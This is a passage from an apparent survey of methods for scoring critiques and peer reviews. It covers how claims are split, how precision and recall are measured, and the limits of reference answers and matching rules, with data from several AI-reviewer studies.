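
A conditional has two clauses but usually makes one claim, so unlike a sentence joined by "and", it can't be split without changing what the critic said. Suppose a critic writes, "If the cycle means one orbit of the Earth, the right figure is 27.3 days." Splitting this into "The cycle means one orbit" and "The right figure is 27.3 days" would attribute two statements to the critic that they never made. The original sentence is true even though the chatbot's user was asking about full moons. Russell called sentences built with "if", "and" or "or" molecular, but Gunjal and Durrett use the word differently.

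"A is wrong because B" contains at least three things to check: whether A is wrong, whether B is true, and whether B is the reason. For example, a critic could write that the 35-day figure is wrong because the Moon has no atmosphere. Both halves are true, but the lack of an atmosphere has nothing to do with the figure. If the grader splits the sentence into halves, as Sun and colleagues do in their flour example, the critic gets credit for two true claims even though the argument is worthless. Ryu's team would have to add a premise linking the atmosphere to the length of the cycle, and that premise would be false.

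*Beyond Human-Likeness* (Yang, Thelwall and He, 2026) keeps each criticism whole instead of splitting it, and labels its parts using a scheme by the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. The main parts are the claim, the data that supports it, and the warrant, the reasoning that connects the two. In "The figure is wrong, because full moons are 29.5 days apart", the warrant would be that the cycle runs from one full moon to the next. Yang's team labelled hundreds of thousands of criticisms from a large AI conference and found that a model's criticisms were more likely than human ones to contain explicit reasoning.

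Keeping the parts together preserves the argument, but it is difficult to label which criticisms contain such reasoning. A human and two models each labelled a sample of 150 criticisms. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement with the human was 0.73 for Qwen3 but only 0.31 for Gemma3, the model used for the main results.

Comparisons are easier to handle. Splitting "Answer B is clearer than Answer A" into a claim about each answer changes its meaning, because both answers could be clear or both unclear. Li and colleagues' rule prevents this split.

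Hedges need to stay in the claim too. "The improvement may be due to chance" is much weaker than "The improvement is due to chance", and an extractor that drops "may" turns a reasonable caution into a possible error. But keeping hedges gives critics an easy way to raise their precision, because a claim that something may be true is hard to refute. Yang and colleagues record hedges separately from the strength of the argument. Gusev tells the model to count a softened criticism like any other, which makes sense when the aim is to find out whether a reviewer raised a problem.

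Researchers treat repeated points in at least four ways. Gusev merges them. In their guidelines, Sun and colleagues favour removing them as redundant, although three versions of one complaint survived in the Kevin and Nick example. Li and colleagues keep every repetition, but their scoring lets each reference point match only one claim, so a critic who repeats a point gains nothing and loses precision. The prompt that Wang and colleagues use to reward models is the harshest, giving a score of zero to a critique that repeats itself. These choices reflect how the score is used. A model in training will repeat a successful point if doing so raises its reward, whereas a human reviewer who mentions a problem twice is probably just emphasising it.

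Advice is not strictly true or false, so a grader has to restate it as a claim. "Add a diagram" can become "The answer has no diagram" or "A diagram would improve the answer", and the first can be true when the second is false. Sun and colleagues count advice as a separate claim, while Gusev treats it as part of the problem it would fix. Under Gusev's rule, a critic who only names a fault gets the same count as one who also explains how to correct it. This rule is fine for comparing which problems reviewers noticed, but it would be a poor way to select critiques for training, since Cen and colleagues got a much worse model when they removed the fixes from its training critiques.

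It can also be unclear whether a question counts as a claim. Gusev counts "Why no error bars?" because it implies that something is missing, but doesn't count a question that only asks how the method works. Ryu's team puts all questions in a separate category and checks whether the paper already answers them.

Gusev skips vague praise, such as "The answer is well written," because it identifies no problem. Li and colleagues keep it, along with unsupported assertions, and leave out only bare verdicts, formatting and introductions that evaluate nothing. Under their rule, padding a critique with vague praise lowers its precision, because such praise will rarely match a specific point in the reference. For vague criticism, Gusev offers a useful test, which is whether the sentence could appear unchanged in a review of most papers in the field. If it could, the model marks the claim as unspecific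 but does not delete it.

### Is there a natural smallest unit?

The best argument that a natural unit exists is that graders have a non-arbitrary place to stop splitting, the point at which no part can be true while another is false. Stopping earlier may hide a mixture of truth and error under a single label, and splitting further leaves pieces that can't be true or false. On this view, disagreements about how to split a sentence are like disagreements about a measurement, and better methods should reduce them.

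Similarly, two bugs that must be fixed on two different lines are two problems, however a critic describes them. Gusev's results give this some support. Luna and three other models, given the same instructions, found nearly the same number of claims per review (7.6 for Luna and 7.4 for the others on average) and mostly quoted the same passages. But all four were following the same rule, so their agreement shows only that the rule is clear enough to follow, and it may not pick out a natural unit.

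The argument for treating the choice of split as a convention is that several ways of splitting a text can all be faithful to it. Wanner and colleagues' range of 20.0 to 42.3 claims per biography includes only claims that the sentences support, so the lower number is not simply the result of mistakes. Experts' splits can also be divided further. Kim and colleagues' team had split 218 reviews into 1,930 criticisms, and when Gusev later ran Luna on these, it found more than one claim in 30.0% of them.

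Even "one fix" depends on a decision about what a fix is. Under Gusev's instructions, two missing comparisons count as two problems, even if one new table could supply both. "Many grammatical errors" counts as one problem, and so does a single confusing "However", so forty grammar mistakes count the same as one badly chosen word. This rule is workable, but it probably doesn't follow from the paper under review.

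The case for treating the division into claims as a convention seems stronger, at least for critiques. A grader can use the truth test to detect a claim that is too large, but not to decide whether a reason belongs with its conclusion, whether advice is separate from the fault it corrects, or whether a repeated point counts twice. Those decisions depend on the purpose of the score. Whatever the purpose, though, the claims must be faithful to what the critic said.

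A unit set by convention can still support firm conclusions, as long as it stays the same throughout a comparison. Gusev found that reviews of the same ICLR paper shared 12.0% of the problems they raised in 2026 and 21.3% in 2027. With a looser unit, which matches two criticisms if they concern the same part of the paper, the figures were 33.6% and 44.0%. The looser unit gives much higher figures, but the rise in percentage points is about the same.

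Precision and recall can use different units. A grader could measure precision by checking each small statement in a critique, to catch false asides, and measure recall by whole problems, so that a critique isn't penalized for leaving out obvious facts.

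## Precision: when a claim in a critique is true

A critique's precision depends on which of its claims the grader accepts. The grader can test a claim for truth, relevance or a match with the reference critique. A claim is true if the fault it describes exists in the work, relevant if that fault makes the work worse, and a match if the reference critique makes the same point. MetaCritique tests only for truth, and the narrower definition of precision requires only a match. Anyone who reads either score as the share of a critique worth acting on is assuming that the accepted claims are also relevant.

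### One review, three precisions

The expert comments that Kim and colleagues collected include clear cases of each kind. GPT-5.2 reviewed a paper that used a neural network to calculate wavefunctions, the mathematical descriptions of electrons in a material. The model pointed out that the text and the algorithm gave different versions of the central formula, and it opened the authors' code to investigate. Readers could not tell which version the authors had run, so they could not reproduce the work. The criticism is true and important, but no other reviewer, human or AI, had checked this, so it matches nothing in the human reviews.

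GPT-5.2 also criticized a particle physics paper from CERN for not documenting its analysis in enough detail for outsiders to repeat it. The expert agreed that the details were missing, but explained that CERN keeps them internally and does not expect authors to publish them. The criticism is therefore true but irrelevant to this paper. Claude Opus 4.5's criticism that an air-quality paper ignored a known bias in climate models was false, because the paper contained a procedure for correcting that bias.

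Suppose a review contains one criticism of each of these three kinds, none of which matches the reference critique, and a fourth that is true, important and in the reference. The review's precision is 3/4 if we count true criticisms, 2/4 if we count those that are both true and relevant, and 1/4 if we count those that match the reference.

A false claim can also match if the critique and the reference contain the same mistake, so matching is a poor test of truth. In the study by Kim and colleagues, experts judged 84.4% of the AI criticisms that a human had also made to be correct, and 81.8% of those that no human had made, a difference small enough to be chance. Matching was a slightly better guide to importance. Among the correct criticisms, 63.5% of those with a human match got the top rating for significance, against 57.6% of the others.

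### How the choice of test changes the ranking

Kim's team had scientists rate criticisms of papers in their own subfield, which took 469 hours. The scientists first decided whether each criticism was correct and clearly stated. If so, they rated it as significant, marginally significant (a typo, for instance) or not significant. For criticisms that were at least marginally significant, they then decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. The table shows the results for three AI reviewers and for the humans the scientists picked as the best and worst reviewer of each paper. The last column gives the share of criticisms that were correct, fully significant and well supported.

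| Reviewer | Correct | Mean significance if correct (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

The best human ranks first of the five on truth alone but fourth on all three tests together. Only GPT-5.2's lead over the best human on the combined tests is statistically reliable. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, while the humans had no limit and averaged 8.8. A limit probably encourages reviewers to leave out complaints about typos, which may explain part of the AI reviewers' advantage in significance.

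Relevance is also harder to agree on than truth. Two experts independently rated 908 of the criticisms and agreed on correctness in 85.8% of cases, but on significance in only 59.9%. Ryu and colleagues had the same difficulty when deciding what their method should measure. They asked three graduate students to explain what was wrong with weak review points. If one student called a point minor or out of scope, the other two usually disagreed, but if one said that the reviewer had misunderstood the paper, at least one other usually agreed. The team therefore decided to measure only mistakes. This makes the labels more reproducible, but a trivial, accurate complaint gets a full score.

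Even the agreement on correctness is weaker than it looks. Most criticisms are correct, so two raters who both say "correct" most of the time will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.28 here, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That value implies that the raters would have agreed on about 80% of the criticisms by chance alone. Kim's team prefers a statistic designed for lopsided labels like these, which gives 0.82. The experts disagreed on 14% of the criticisms, roughly the same share as they marked incorrect in GPT-5.2's reviews. A single label of "incorrect" is therefore weak evidence, though averages over hundreds of criticisms can still be informative.

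Precision changes again when a model replaces the experts. In the automatic benchmark that Kim and colleagues built from most of the same papers, an AI grader applies the three tests. It passed 88.9% of GPT-5.2's criticisms on all three, whereas the experts had passed 60.0% on all three and judged only 86.2% correct. For Gemini 3.0 Pro, the grader passed 53.4% and the experts 50.2%. The grader seems far more lenient with some reviewers than with others. GPT-5.4's precision of 93.81% comes from the same benchmark, so it should not be compared with the experts' percentages.

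### Claims of absence

AI reviewers often wrongly claim that a paper lacks something, such as a comparison with an existing method, even though such claims look easy to check. Experts described weaknesses of the AI reviews in 260 comments, and 37 of these concerned something that the AI called missing but the paper contained. In the air-quality paper, for example, the "missing" correction for bias was in lines 489 to 496. Kim and colleagues suspect that the AI reviewers lose track of details when they have to summarise what they have read to make room for more. There was a lot to read, as the papers came with an average of 5.5 supplementary files and almost 300 code files.

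A grader can make the same mistake as the critic. *Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models check reviewers' claims against the papers under review. In one setup, a search program gave the model only the ten passages most similar to the claim. Even the best search method missed the relevant section almost half the time. A failed search leaves the grader without support for a claim that something is in the paper, and it looks like confirmation of a claim that something is missing.

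A safer way to check a claim of absence has four steps:

1. Specify what is supposed to be missing. "No baseline comparison" could mean that the paper compares its method with nothing, or that it leaves out one strong rival.
2. Search the whole work, including appendices, figures and code.
3. Label the claim false if the item turns up, true if a complete search finds nothing, and undetermined if the grader could see only part of the work.
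4. Decide separately whether the item belongs in the work.

The last step is necessary because every text leaves out almost everything. A critic could list things that the chatbot's answer about the Moon does not mention, such as tides and Neil Armstrong, and get a truth-only precision of 1 without saying anything useful.

The wording of the label definitions matters too. When Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues had models produce the reference labels from the papers, the prompt included the example that "the paper lacks comparison with baseline X" counts as supported if the paper does lack it. The prompt for the models under test had no such example, and its instructions were to choose "not determined" when the relevant evidence is absent and nothing contradicts the claim. That description also fits a paper without the comparison, so a model could follow the instructions and still get the wrong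 answer.

### Advice

"The answer should be more concise" could mean that the answer contains unnecessary words, which a grader can check by cutting words and seeing whether any content is lost. It could also mean that a shorter answer would suit the reader better, which depends on the reader, since an expert may want one sentence where a child needs five.

Ryu and colleagues separate the predictions and opinions in a reviewer's advice by reconstructing the argument behind it. One reviewer suggested that a paper on prompting could have used a single prompt instead of several. The reconstructed premises include a prediction, that one prompt would cost less to run, and an opinion, that the trade-off between cost and performance would be interesting to examine. If a grader marked the whole suggestion false, a reader could not tell whether the grader doubted the saving or found the trade-off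 uninteresting.

Another way to check advice is to follow it and compare the work before and after. The review service that Kim and colleagues released would make this easier, because it attaches a proposed edit or code patch to each criticism. But this tests whether the advice is useful, not whether the critic's reasons are true. A critic may be right to recommend deleting a redundant paragraph even if their reason is a mistaken belief that the paragraph is wrong.

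MetaCritique has no label for a claim that is neither true nor false. If the grading model takes the prompt by Sun and colleagues literally, it has to label a lot of reasonable advice false, because nothing in the question or the reference answer strictly implies, for example, that an explanation should be shorter. In the Kevin and Nick example, GPT-4 still accepted the advice to be clearer and more concise. A critic who gives a lot of advice can therefore gain or lose precision depending on how literally the grading model takes the prompt.

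### Matters of taste

Suppose six of ten qualified readers find a paper hard to follow. A grader who labels the claim "the paper is hard to follow" as true disregards four of them, and one who labels it false disregards the majority. The grader could instead give the claim 0.6 of a point, which preserves the split but requires ten readers. It would take less work to leave opinions out of precision and report them separately.

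Opinions are hard to leave out when extracting claims. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues told their extraction model to list only specific, factual claims, not opinions, but when a model later sorted the 800 claims in the dataset, it classed 356 as subjective.

*CLAIMCHECK* (Ou, Walden et al., 2025) includes opinions and uses graded ratings instead of true-or-false labels. It contains 168 criticisms from 60 reviews of papers that NeurIPS rejected. AI researchers rated each criticism from 1 to 5 on how well-founded it was, and also on how much it rested on subjective factors, such as interest in the topic. They also labelled the type of problem it raised, such as insufficient evidence or a lack of novelty. The team included only criticisms that dispute something the paper asserts, leaving out complaints about missing experiments or related work, which it suspects are even harder for a model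 to find.

In a trial on five reviews, five researchers rated the same criticisms. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.13 for one of the two ratings and 0.18 for the other. The paper's text and table swap these two values. Agreement on whether a criticism concerned novelty was 0.78. Only one researcher rated each criticism in the main dataset, so a "well-founded" rating there is one expert's opinion.

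The language models showed the same pattern. OpenAI's o1 reached an agreement of 0.95 with the researchers on whether a criticism concerned novelty, but only 0.27 on how well-founded it was. Words such as "novel" make the topic of a criticism easy to recognise, while judging whether the criticism is right requires understanding the paper.

Ou's team also asked models to write their own criticism of a given assertion in a paper. GPT-4o compared these criticisms with what the reviewers had written about the same assertion, and judged more than 80% of them to be about a different problem. The team points out that this doesn't make them wrong, but many were vague, and in some the model wrongly claimed that the paper didn't discuss the subject at all. A rule that counts only criticisms matching the reviewers' would have given all of these a score of zero, whether they were vague, wrong or original.

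### Checking premises instead of whole criticisms

Raters also disagree when a criticism is partly right. Ryu and colleagues tested whether checking each premise separately would help. Fifteen graduate students spent 244 hours on 657 points from reviews of 40 papers submitted to ICLR, an AI conference. Of these points, 143 were questions, 92 were criticisms without reasons and 422 were criticisms with reasons. For each criticism with reasons, the students scored the factual accuracy of the whole argument from 1 to 5, then scored each premise. They could judge a premise against the paper, the works it cites or their own knowledge. A score of 1 or 2 meant false, and an argument with even one false premise was labelled "misinformed".

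Three students rated each point and could correct clear mistakes after seeing where they disagreed. Afterwards, their median agreement across the groups of raters was 0.49, well above the figures from Ou and colleagues, though the chance to revise probably explains some of the difference. By these labels, 15.2% of the criticisms were misinformed, and 26.4% of the questions were misinformed because the paper had already answered them.

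Language models then tried to reproduce the students' labels. F1 in the table below measures how well a model found the misinformed criticisms or false premises that the students found, so it rates the model, not the critique. Kappa measures agreement on the scores from 1 to 5, with small differences counting less than large ones.

| Grading model | F1, whole criticism | F1, single premises | F1, premises combined | Kappa, whole criticism | Kappa, single premises |
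|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

Agreement is better on premises for every model. Part of the gain in F1 may come from how arguments are labelled. One false premise is enough to make an argument misinformed, so the combined rule probably labels more arguments as misinformed, and F1 tends to be higher when the target label is more common. But kappa for single premises is at least double that for whole criticisms, so splitting probably does make the judgement easier. Agreement is still only moderate. Most of the remaining errors on arguments were errors of comprehension or reasoning, or cases where a model's answer matched the minority of the students.

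The models did worst on criticisms without reasons, where their F1 ranged from 0 to 0.24. Ryu's team traced 36% of the disagreements to criticisms that expressed a value judgement or gave no support. Splitting such criticisms does not help, because they contain no argument to split.

### When the reference answer is wrong

On average, MetaCritique's reference answers make the grading model more accurate. With them, GPT-4's labels matched the human labellers' for 89.1% of the claims in human-written critiques and 88.0% of those in model-written ones, compared with 86.4% and 81.5% without them. Raters also gave the reference answers an average of 6.51 out of 7. But Sun and colleagues did not measure how a wrong reference answer affects the scores. The human labellers also worked with GPT-4's reference answers, so if they and GPT-4 accepted the same mistake, the comparison would count it as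 agreement.

The Kevin and Nick example shows that one wrong reference answer can reverse the ranking of two critiques. The right answer is Nick. Vicuna-33B's critique called the wrong answer correct and had a precision of 5/7, while the short critique that gave Nick as the answer had a precision of 1. If GPT-4's reference answer had been Kevin and the grading model had used it, Vicuna-33B's claim that "the answer is correct" would have been graded true, raising its precision to at least 6/7. The short critique's claim that the answer should be Nick would have been graded false, lowering its precision to 1/2.

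The prompt's warning about flawed references helps only if the grading model can detect the error in the reference. If the same model wrote the reference, it has already made that error once.

A simple calculation shows why this matters most for able critics. Suppose that each claim takes one side of a yes-or-no question, that a share *p* of the critic's claims are really true, and that the reference takes the wrong side on a share *e* of them. If the critic's mistakes are unrelated to those in the reference, then

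measured precision = *p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e*

The first term covers true claims that agree with a correct reference, and the second covers false claims that agree with a wrong one. With *e* = 0.10, a critic with a true precision of 0.70 scores 0.66, a loss of 0.04. A critic with a true precision of 0.95 scores 0.86, a loss of 0.09, and a perfect critic scores only 0.90.

Suppose the grading model is itself a critic and always agrees with its own reference. Its true precision is 0.90, but it scores 1.00, ahead of both the critic at 0.95 and the perfect one. Real critics fall between these extremes. A critic from the same model family as the grader may share some of the grader's mistakes and score higher as a result, while a more able critic loses marks for being right where the grader is wrong.

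An able critic also has little chance to justify its claims. If it explains in three sentences why the obvious answer is wrong, the grading model compares each resulting claim with the reference and never sees the whole argument. Including the critic's reasons alongside each claim would help, although the grading model might then accept wrong claims that are argued persuasively. Running a program or consulting a known solution is better where possible. Otherwise, if several independently written references disagree, "undetermined" is a more accurate label than "false".

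### 800 claims, labelled twice

Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues labelled the same 800 claims twice, which shows how much the labels depend on the evidence used. The claims come from reviews of 84 papers submitted to NeurIPS and ICLR. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged each claim once from the authors' reply to the reviewer, without the paper, and once from the paper, without the reply. A person settled their disagreements, which covered about 40% of the claims each time.

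| Evidence | Supported | Partially supported | Not supported | Not determined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' reply | 217 | 310 | 189 | 84 |
| Paper | 207 | 93 | 141 | 359 |

"Partially supported" covers claims that are true with a qualification. For example, a reviewer may write that a method beats all its rivals when it beats most of them. To turn these counts into a precision score, a grader has to decide what such claims are worth and what to do with the undetermined ones:

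| Rule | From the reply | From the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Only supported claims count | 217/800 = 27.1% | 207/800 = 25.9% |
| Partial claims count half | 372/800 = 46.5% | 253.5/800 = 31.7% |
| Partial claims count fully | 527/800 = 65.9% | 300/800 = 37.5% |
| Only supported claims count, undetermined dropped | 217/716 = 30.3% | 207/441 = 46.9% |
| Partial claims count half, undetermined dropped | 372/716 = 52.0% | 253.5/441 = 57.5% |
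| Partial claims count fully, undetermined dropped | 527/716 = 73.6% | 300/441 = 68.0% |
| Everything counts unless it is unsupported | 611/800 = 76.4% | 659/800 = 82.4% |

Depending on the rule, the reviewers' precision ranges from 26% to 82%, and which set of labels gives them the higher precision also changes. Giving full credit for partial claims encourages exaggeration. Dropping undetermined claims favours vague critics, because claims too vague to check never count against them. Keeping undetermined claims in the denominator penalises critics who use outside knowledge, for instance to say that someone else published the idea first, because the paper alone isn't enough to check that.

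The two sets also differ claim by claim, giving the same label to only 175 of the 800 claims (21.9%). Randomly shuffling the labels in one set would still produce about 163 matches. Knowing whether a reviewer's claim is supported according to the authors therefore barely helps predict whether it is supported according to the paper. Because agreement is so close to chance, most of the 175 matches could be coincidences, though Daghighfarsoodeh's team treats them as a more reliable subset.

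Both sets are imperfect tests of truth. The first records what the authors conceded, and authors have reasons to dispute a valid criticism or to be polite about a bad one. Ryu and colleagues found that showing a grading model the authors' reply raised its F1 for detecting misinformed points from 0.45 to 0.50 overall, but lowered it for criticisms without reasons. They suspect that the authors' bias influenced the model. The second set covers only what the paper's text can settle, which excludes much of what reviewers are asked to judge.

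Two people labelled 300 of the claims by hand, and the automatic labels matched theirs in 271 cases (90.3%). The paper's table describes the automatic labels as those from the manuscript, but its totals fit only the labels from the replies, since 38 of the 300 are undetermined and the manuscript labels would give about 135. The check therefore suggests that the models can tell what authors said in reply to a reviewer, but it doesn't show that the authors were right.

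The team then tested language models as graders in five other setups, with the whole paper or with retrieved passages. The best result on the manuscript labels was 51.4%, by o4-mini with retrieved passages. With the whole paper it scored 44.2%, slightly less than the 44.9% it would have scored by always answering "not determined". On the labels from the replies, no model exceeded 32.4%, while always answering "partially supported" would have scored 38.8%. This is unsurprising, since the models had no access to the replies they were supposed to predict.

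Graders did much better on 500 claims taken from the papers themselves, all of them supported, and o4-mini accepted 90.4% of these. The team also examined 150 errors by all five models. In 55.3% of them, the model was too strict. It had found the right passage but did not rate the claim as fully supported because a detail, such as an exact count, was missing. In another 36.0%, the search had not found the passage. Both kinds of error would lower the precision score of a perfectly accurate critic.

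The share of claims that graders reject outright varies less than precision does. It is 23.6% when claims are checked against the authors' replies and 17.6% when they are checked against the papers. Ryu's team found 15.2% of criticisms misinformed, and experts in the study by Kim and colleagues marked 8% to 21% of human criticisms as incorrect. Reporting this share separately from partial and undetermined claims would make studies easier to compare. Graders can reject similar shares of claims but disagree about which ones are wrong. The authors' replies contradicted 189 claims and the papers contradicted 141, but only 43 claims were in both groups.

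## Recall: which points a critique should have raised

To measure recall, a grader needs a list of the points the critic should have raised, but real papers and programs do not come with one. Researchers take the list from a model's critique, one human critique, several human critiques combined, or the work itself. Each source leaves out different points, so a recall score is hard to interpret without knowing where the list came from.

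### Where the list comes from

A model-written reference critique is the cheapest option and can be produced for any answer. Sun and colleagues asked two postgraduate students to rate GPT-4's reference critiques, and the average rating was 6.56 out of 7. This is better evidence that the critiques are accurate than that they are complete, because raters can check the statements in a critique but will notice a missing point only if they find the fault themselves.

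A single human critique can be a poor reference. CodeReviewer, a widely used dataset, pairs each code change with one comment a programmer left on GitHub. In *CRScore*, Naik, Alenius and colleagues (2024) rated such comments from 1 to 5 on how well they cover the necessary information without straying from it. The programmers' comments averaged 2.13, barely above the average of 1.99 for nine automatic systems and well below the 2.90 for the best system, GPT-3.5.

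Even a good comment covers only part of what a reviewer could say. One change in the dataset added a check for an all-zero identifier. The programmer wondered whether the check would slow the program down, while a model questioned whether it was the right check. Naik and colleagues consider both comments valid, but the model's comment would have zero recall if the programmer's were the reference.

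Combining several reviews gives a longer list. Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, did this for 50 submissions to the AI conference ICLR and 31 papers in *Nature Communications*, which averaged between three and four reviews each. GPT-5.5 split the reviews into single points, and the weaknesses from all of a paper's human reviewers together became the reference. The team also tracked down the versions the reviewers had read, because authors usually fix some of the problems before publication, and a critic who reads the final version cannot find those.

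A combined list is still incomplete. Gusev found that a third ICLR review adds more than five new problems to those in the first two. The grader also has to decide whether to merge repeated points. Suppose one reviewer raises points A and B, another raises A and C, and the critic raises only A. If A stays on the list twice, recall is 2/4, the same as the average of the scores against each reviewer. If the grader merges the copies, recall is 1/3. Fichtl and colleagues describe no merging across reviewers, so a point that three reviewers raised probably counts three times.

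### CRScore: a list derived from the code

Naik and colleagues avoid human references by generating the list from the code change itself. They call the items on it pseudo-references. CRScore works in four steps:

1. A small language model lists claims about the change, both what it does and what its consequences might be. The team trained the model on claims that GPT-4 had written for 1,000 code changes.
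2. Programs that inspect code without running it add errors and "code smells", signs of poor design such as a variable that nothing uses.
3. Another model turns each pseudo-reference and each sentence of the review into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their lists.
4. A pseudo-reference counts as covered if its similarity to at least one sentence of the review exceeds 0.73.

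Comprehensiveness, which corresponds to recall, is the share of pseudo-references that the review covers. Conciseness, which corresponds to precision, is the share of the review's sentences that are similar enough to some pseudo-reference. Relevance, the overall score, is the harmonic mean of the two.

Suppose a change makes a program read its settings from a file, and the pseudo-references are "The program now reads settings from a file", "The program may fail if the file is missing" and "The variable `tmp` is never used". If a reviewer asks only what happens when there is no settings file, the question should cover the second item, so comprehensiveness is 1/3. The question might also be similar enough to the first item to raise the score to 2/3, although that item describes the change rather than criticising it.

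Two members of the team checked the model's claims for 300 code changes in Python, Java and JavaScript. About 83% were correct, and the rest were wrong or impossible to verify from the change. The checkers also added claims the model had missed, which amounted to 2.5% to 8.9% of the original list, depending on the language. The true share of missing claims could be higher, because the checkers started from the model's list and may not have thought of everything it left out.

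The matching is less reliable than the lists. On about 5,700 pairs of pseudo-references and reviews, matching at a similarity threshold of 0.73 found 69% of the matches that people had marked, but only 52% of the matches it found were right. The method tends to underrate short comments such as "Why do we need these imports", because they contain few words to compare, and to overrate reviews that quote code.

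Still, errors partly cancel out over many reviews. CRScore's ranking of the nine systems correlated at 0.95 with the human ranking. For individual reviews, its correlation with human ratings was 0.54, compared with 0.61 for GPT-4o, which judged each review as a whole using the programmer's comment as a reference. Both CRScore figures may be somewhat high, because the human raters worked from a corrected version of CRScore's own list.

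A more basic limitation is that many of the pseudo-references describe a change without identifying anything wrong with it. A reviewer can therefore cover many of them by paraphrasing the change, but gets no credit for finding a serious bug that is not on the list. Naik and colleagues suggest adding tools that detect security and efficiency problems, which would help with this.

### What it takes to cover a point

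Two criticisms can be about the same thing without making the same point. Kim and colleagues give the example of two reviewers who both object to Figure 2 of a paper, one because it has no error bars and the other because of its colours. Fixing the colours would not address the missing error bars.

MetaCritique requires entailment, so the critique must state or imply the reference claim. Fichtl and colleagues require the same specific point but allow one reviewer to put it more generally than another. They also give their grading model the paper, which helps determine whether two differently worded criticisms concern the same passage. A looser rule accepts any shared piece of information as a match. The table applies these rules to the reference claim "None of the figures has error bars."

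| Critic's claim | Same topic | Some shared information | Same specific point | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The colours in Figure 2 are hard to tell apart." | Yes | No | No | No |
| "Figure 2 has no error bars." | Yes | Yes | Probably | No |
| "The paper does not show error bars anywhere." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The second claim fails the entailment test because other figures might have error bars. Entailment works in one direction only, so if the second claim were the reference, a critic who made the third would cover it.

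The matching rule can change how AI reviewers compare with human ones. In the study by Kim and colleagues, a second human reviewer criticised the same part of the paper for 43.8% of the first reviewer's criticisms, and an AI reviewer did so for 64.2%. When a match also required the same criticism, the shares were 25.8% and 27.1%. An AI reviewer therefore looks much more thorough than a human when criticisms are matched by topic, but about equally thorough when they are matched by substance. Three AI reviewers together reached 83.0% by topic and 46.3% by substance.

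People also find these decisions difficult. In Sun and colleagues' data, GPT-4's entailment labels matched the human labels for about 86% of the reference claims, and a student who repeated part of the task matched them no more often.

Numerical similarity, which CRScore uses, takes less compute than asking a large language model about every pair. Fichtl and colleagues tried both on the same lists of criticisms and got nearly equal average coverage, 0.36 with numerical similarity and 0.37 with GPT-5.5. But the two methods often matched different pairs, and their scores for individual papers had a correlation of only 0.50. Similarity may be good enough for estimating an average over many papers, but it is a weak basis for telling one reviewer which points they missed.

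### Atomic recall in PRAIB

For *PRAIB*, a benchmark of AI reviewers' behaviour, Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026) had five models review papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS. For the 2025 papers, they split the human and AI reviews into single strengths and weaknesses, keeping as close as possible to the reviewers' words. Atomic recall is the share of the human items covered by at least one item in the AI review. The mean was 0.79 for weaknesses and 0.89 for strengths.

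| Reviewer | Weaknesses per review | Recall of weaknesses | Strengths per review | Recall of strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.33 | 0.70 | 5.19 | 0.92 |
| OpenReviewer | 6.25 | 0.73 | 4.03 | 0.78 |
| Gemma 3 | 7.06 | 0.77 | 6.66 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3.5 | 6.93 | 0.84 | 6.08 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5 | 10.22 | 0.93 | 7.71 | 0.94 |
| Human | 5.58 | – | 3.74 | – |

Strengths are easier to cover partly because praise is often broad. In Fichtl and colleagues' data, one general compliment from a Llama model matched six separate strengths that human reviewers had listed. Fichtl's team therefore decided to measure coverage of weaknesses only. Żurawicki and colleagues also point out that all five models list more strengths than humans do, which gives the models more chances to match.

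Even the recall of weaknesses seems high, probably mainly because of the matching rule. The grading model, Gemma 3, did not see the paper and only had to decide whether one item contained "at least one substantive piece of information" from the other. Under the stricter rule used by Fichtl and colleagues, the same version of GPT-5 covered 0.52 of the human weaknesses at ICLR, compared with 0.93 in PRAIB. Its reviews in their study were also longer, which should have raised its recall. The papers, prompts and grading models also differed, so the matching rule may not explain the whole gap.

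PRAIB does not include a recall score for human reviewers, so it is hard to know whether 0.79 is good. Another human might have scored higher or lower under the same lenient rule. Gemma 3 was also one of the five reviewers, although any bias towards its own wording was not enough to put it ahead of Qwen3.5 or GPT-5 on weaknesses.

### Longer reviews and a correction for length

Adding a claim to a critique never lowers its recall, and raises it if the claim covers another reference point. A longer critique can therefore have higher recall even if most of the additions are worthless. In PRAIB, GPT-5 listed the most weaknesses and had the highest recall. Length is not the only factor, though, because Qwen3.5 listed slightly fewer weaknesses than Gemma 3 but covered more of those that humans raised.

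In the study by Fichtl and colleagues, GPT-5's ICLR reviews averaged 3,447 words and the human reviews averaged 454. To correct for this difference, the team also calculated how much each reviewer would cover by listing *K* weaknesses, where *K* is the average number listed per human reviewer for that paper. The corrected score is the average coverage over every possible set of *K* weaknesses from the review.

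Suppose the reference for a paper contains four points: there are no error bars, a baseline is missing, the sample is small, and the title is misleading. Dana makes four criticisms. Three match the points about error bars, the baseline and the sample, and one matches nothing. Eli makes only two, about the error bars and the baseline. Dana's raw coverage is 3/4 and Eli's is 2/4.

If *K* is 2, there are six ways to choose two of Dana's criticisms:

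| Criticisms chosen | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Error bars, baseline | 2/4 |
| Error bars, sample | 2/4 |
| Baseline, sample | 2/4 |
| Error bars, unmatched | 1/4 |
| Baseline, unmatched | 1/4 |
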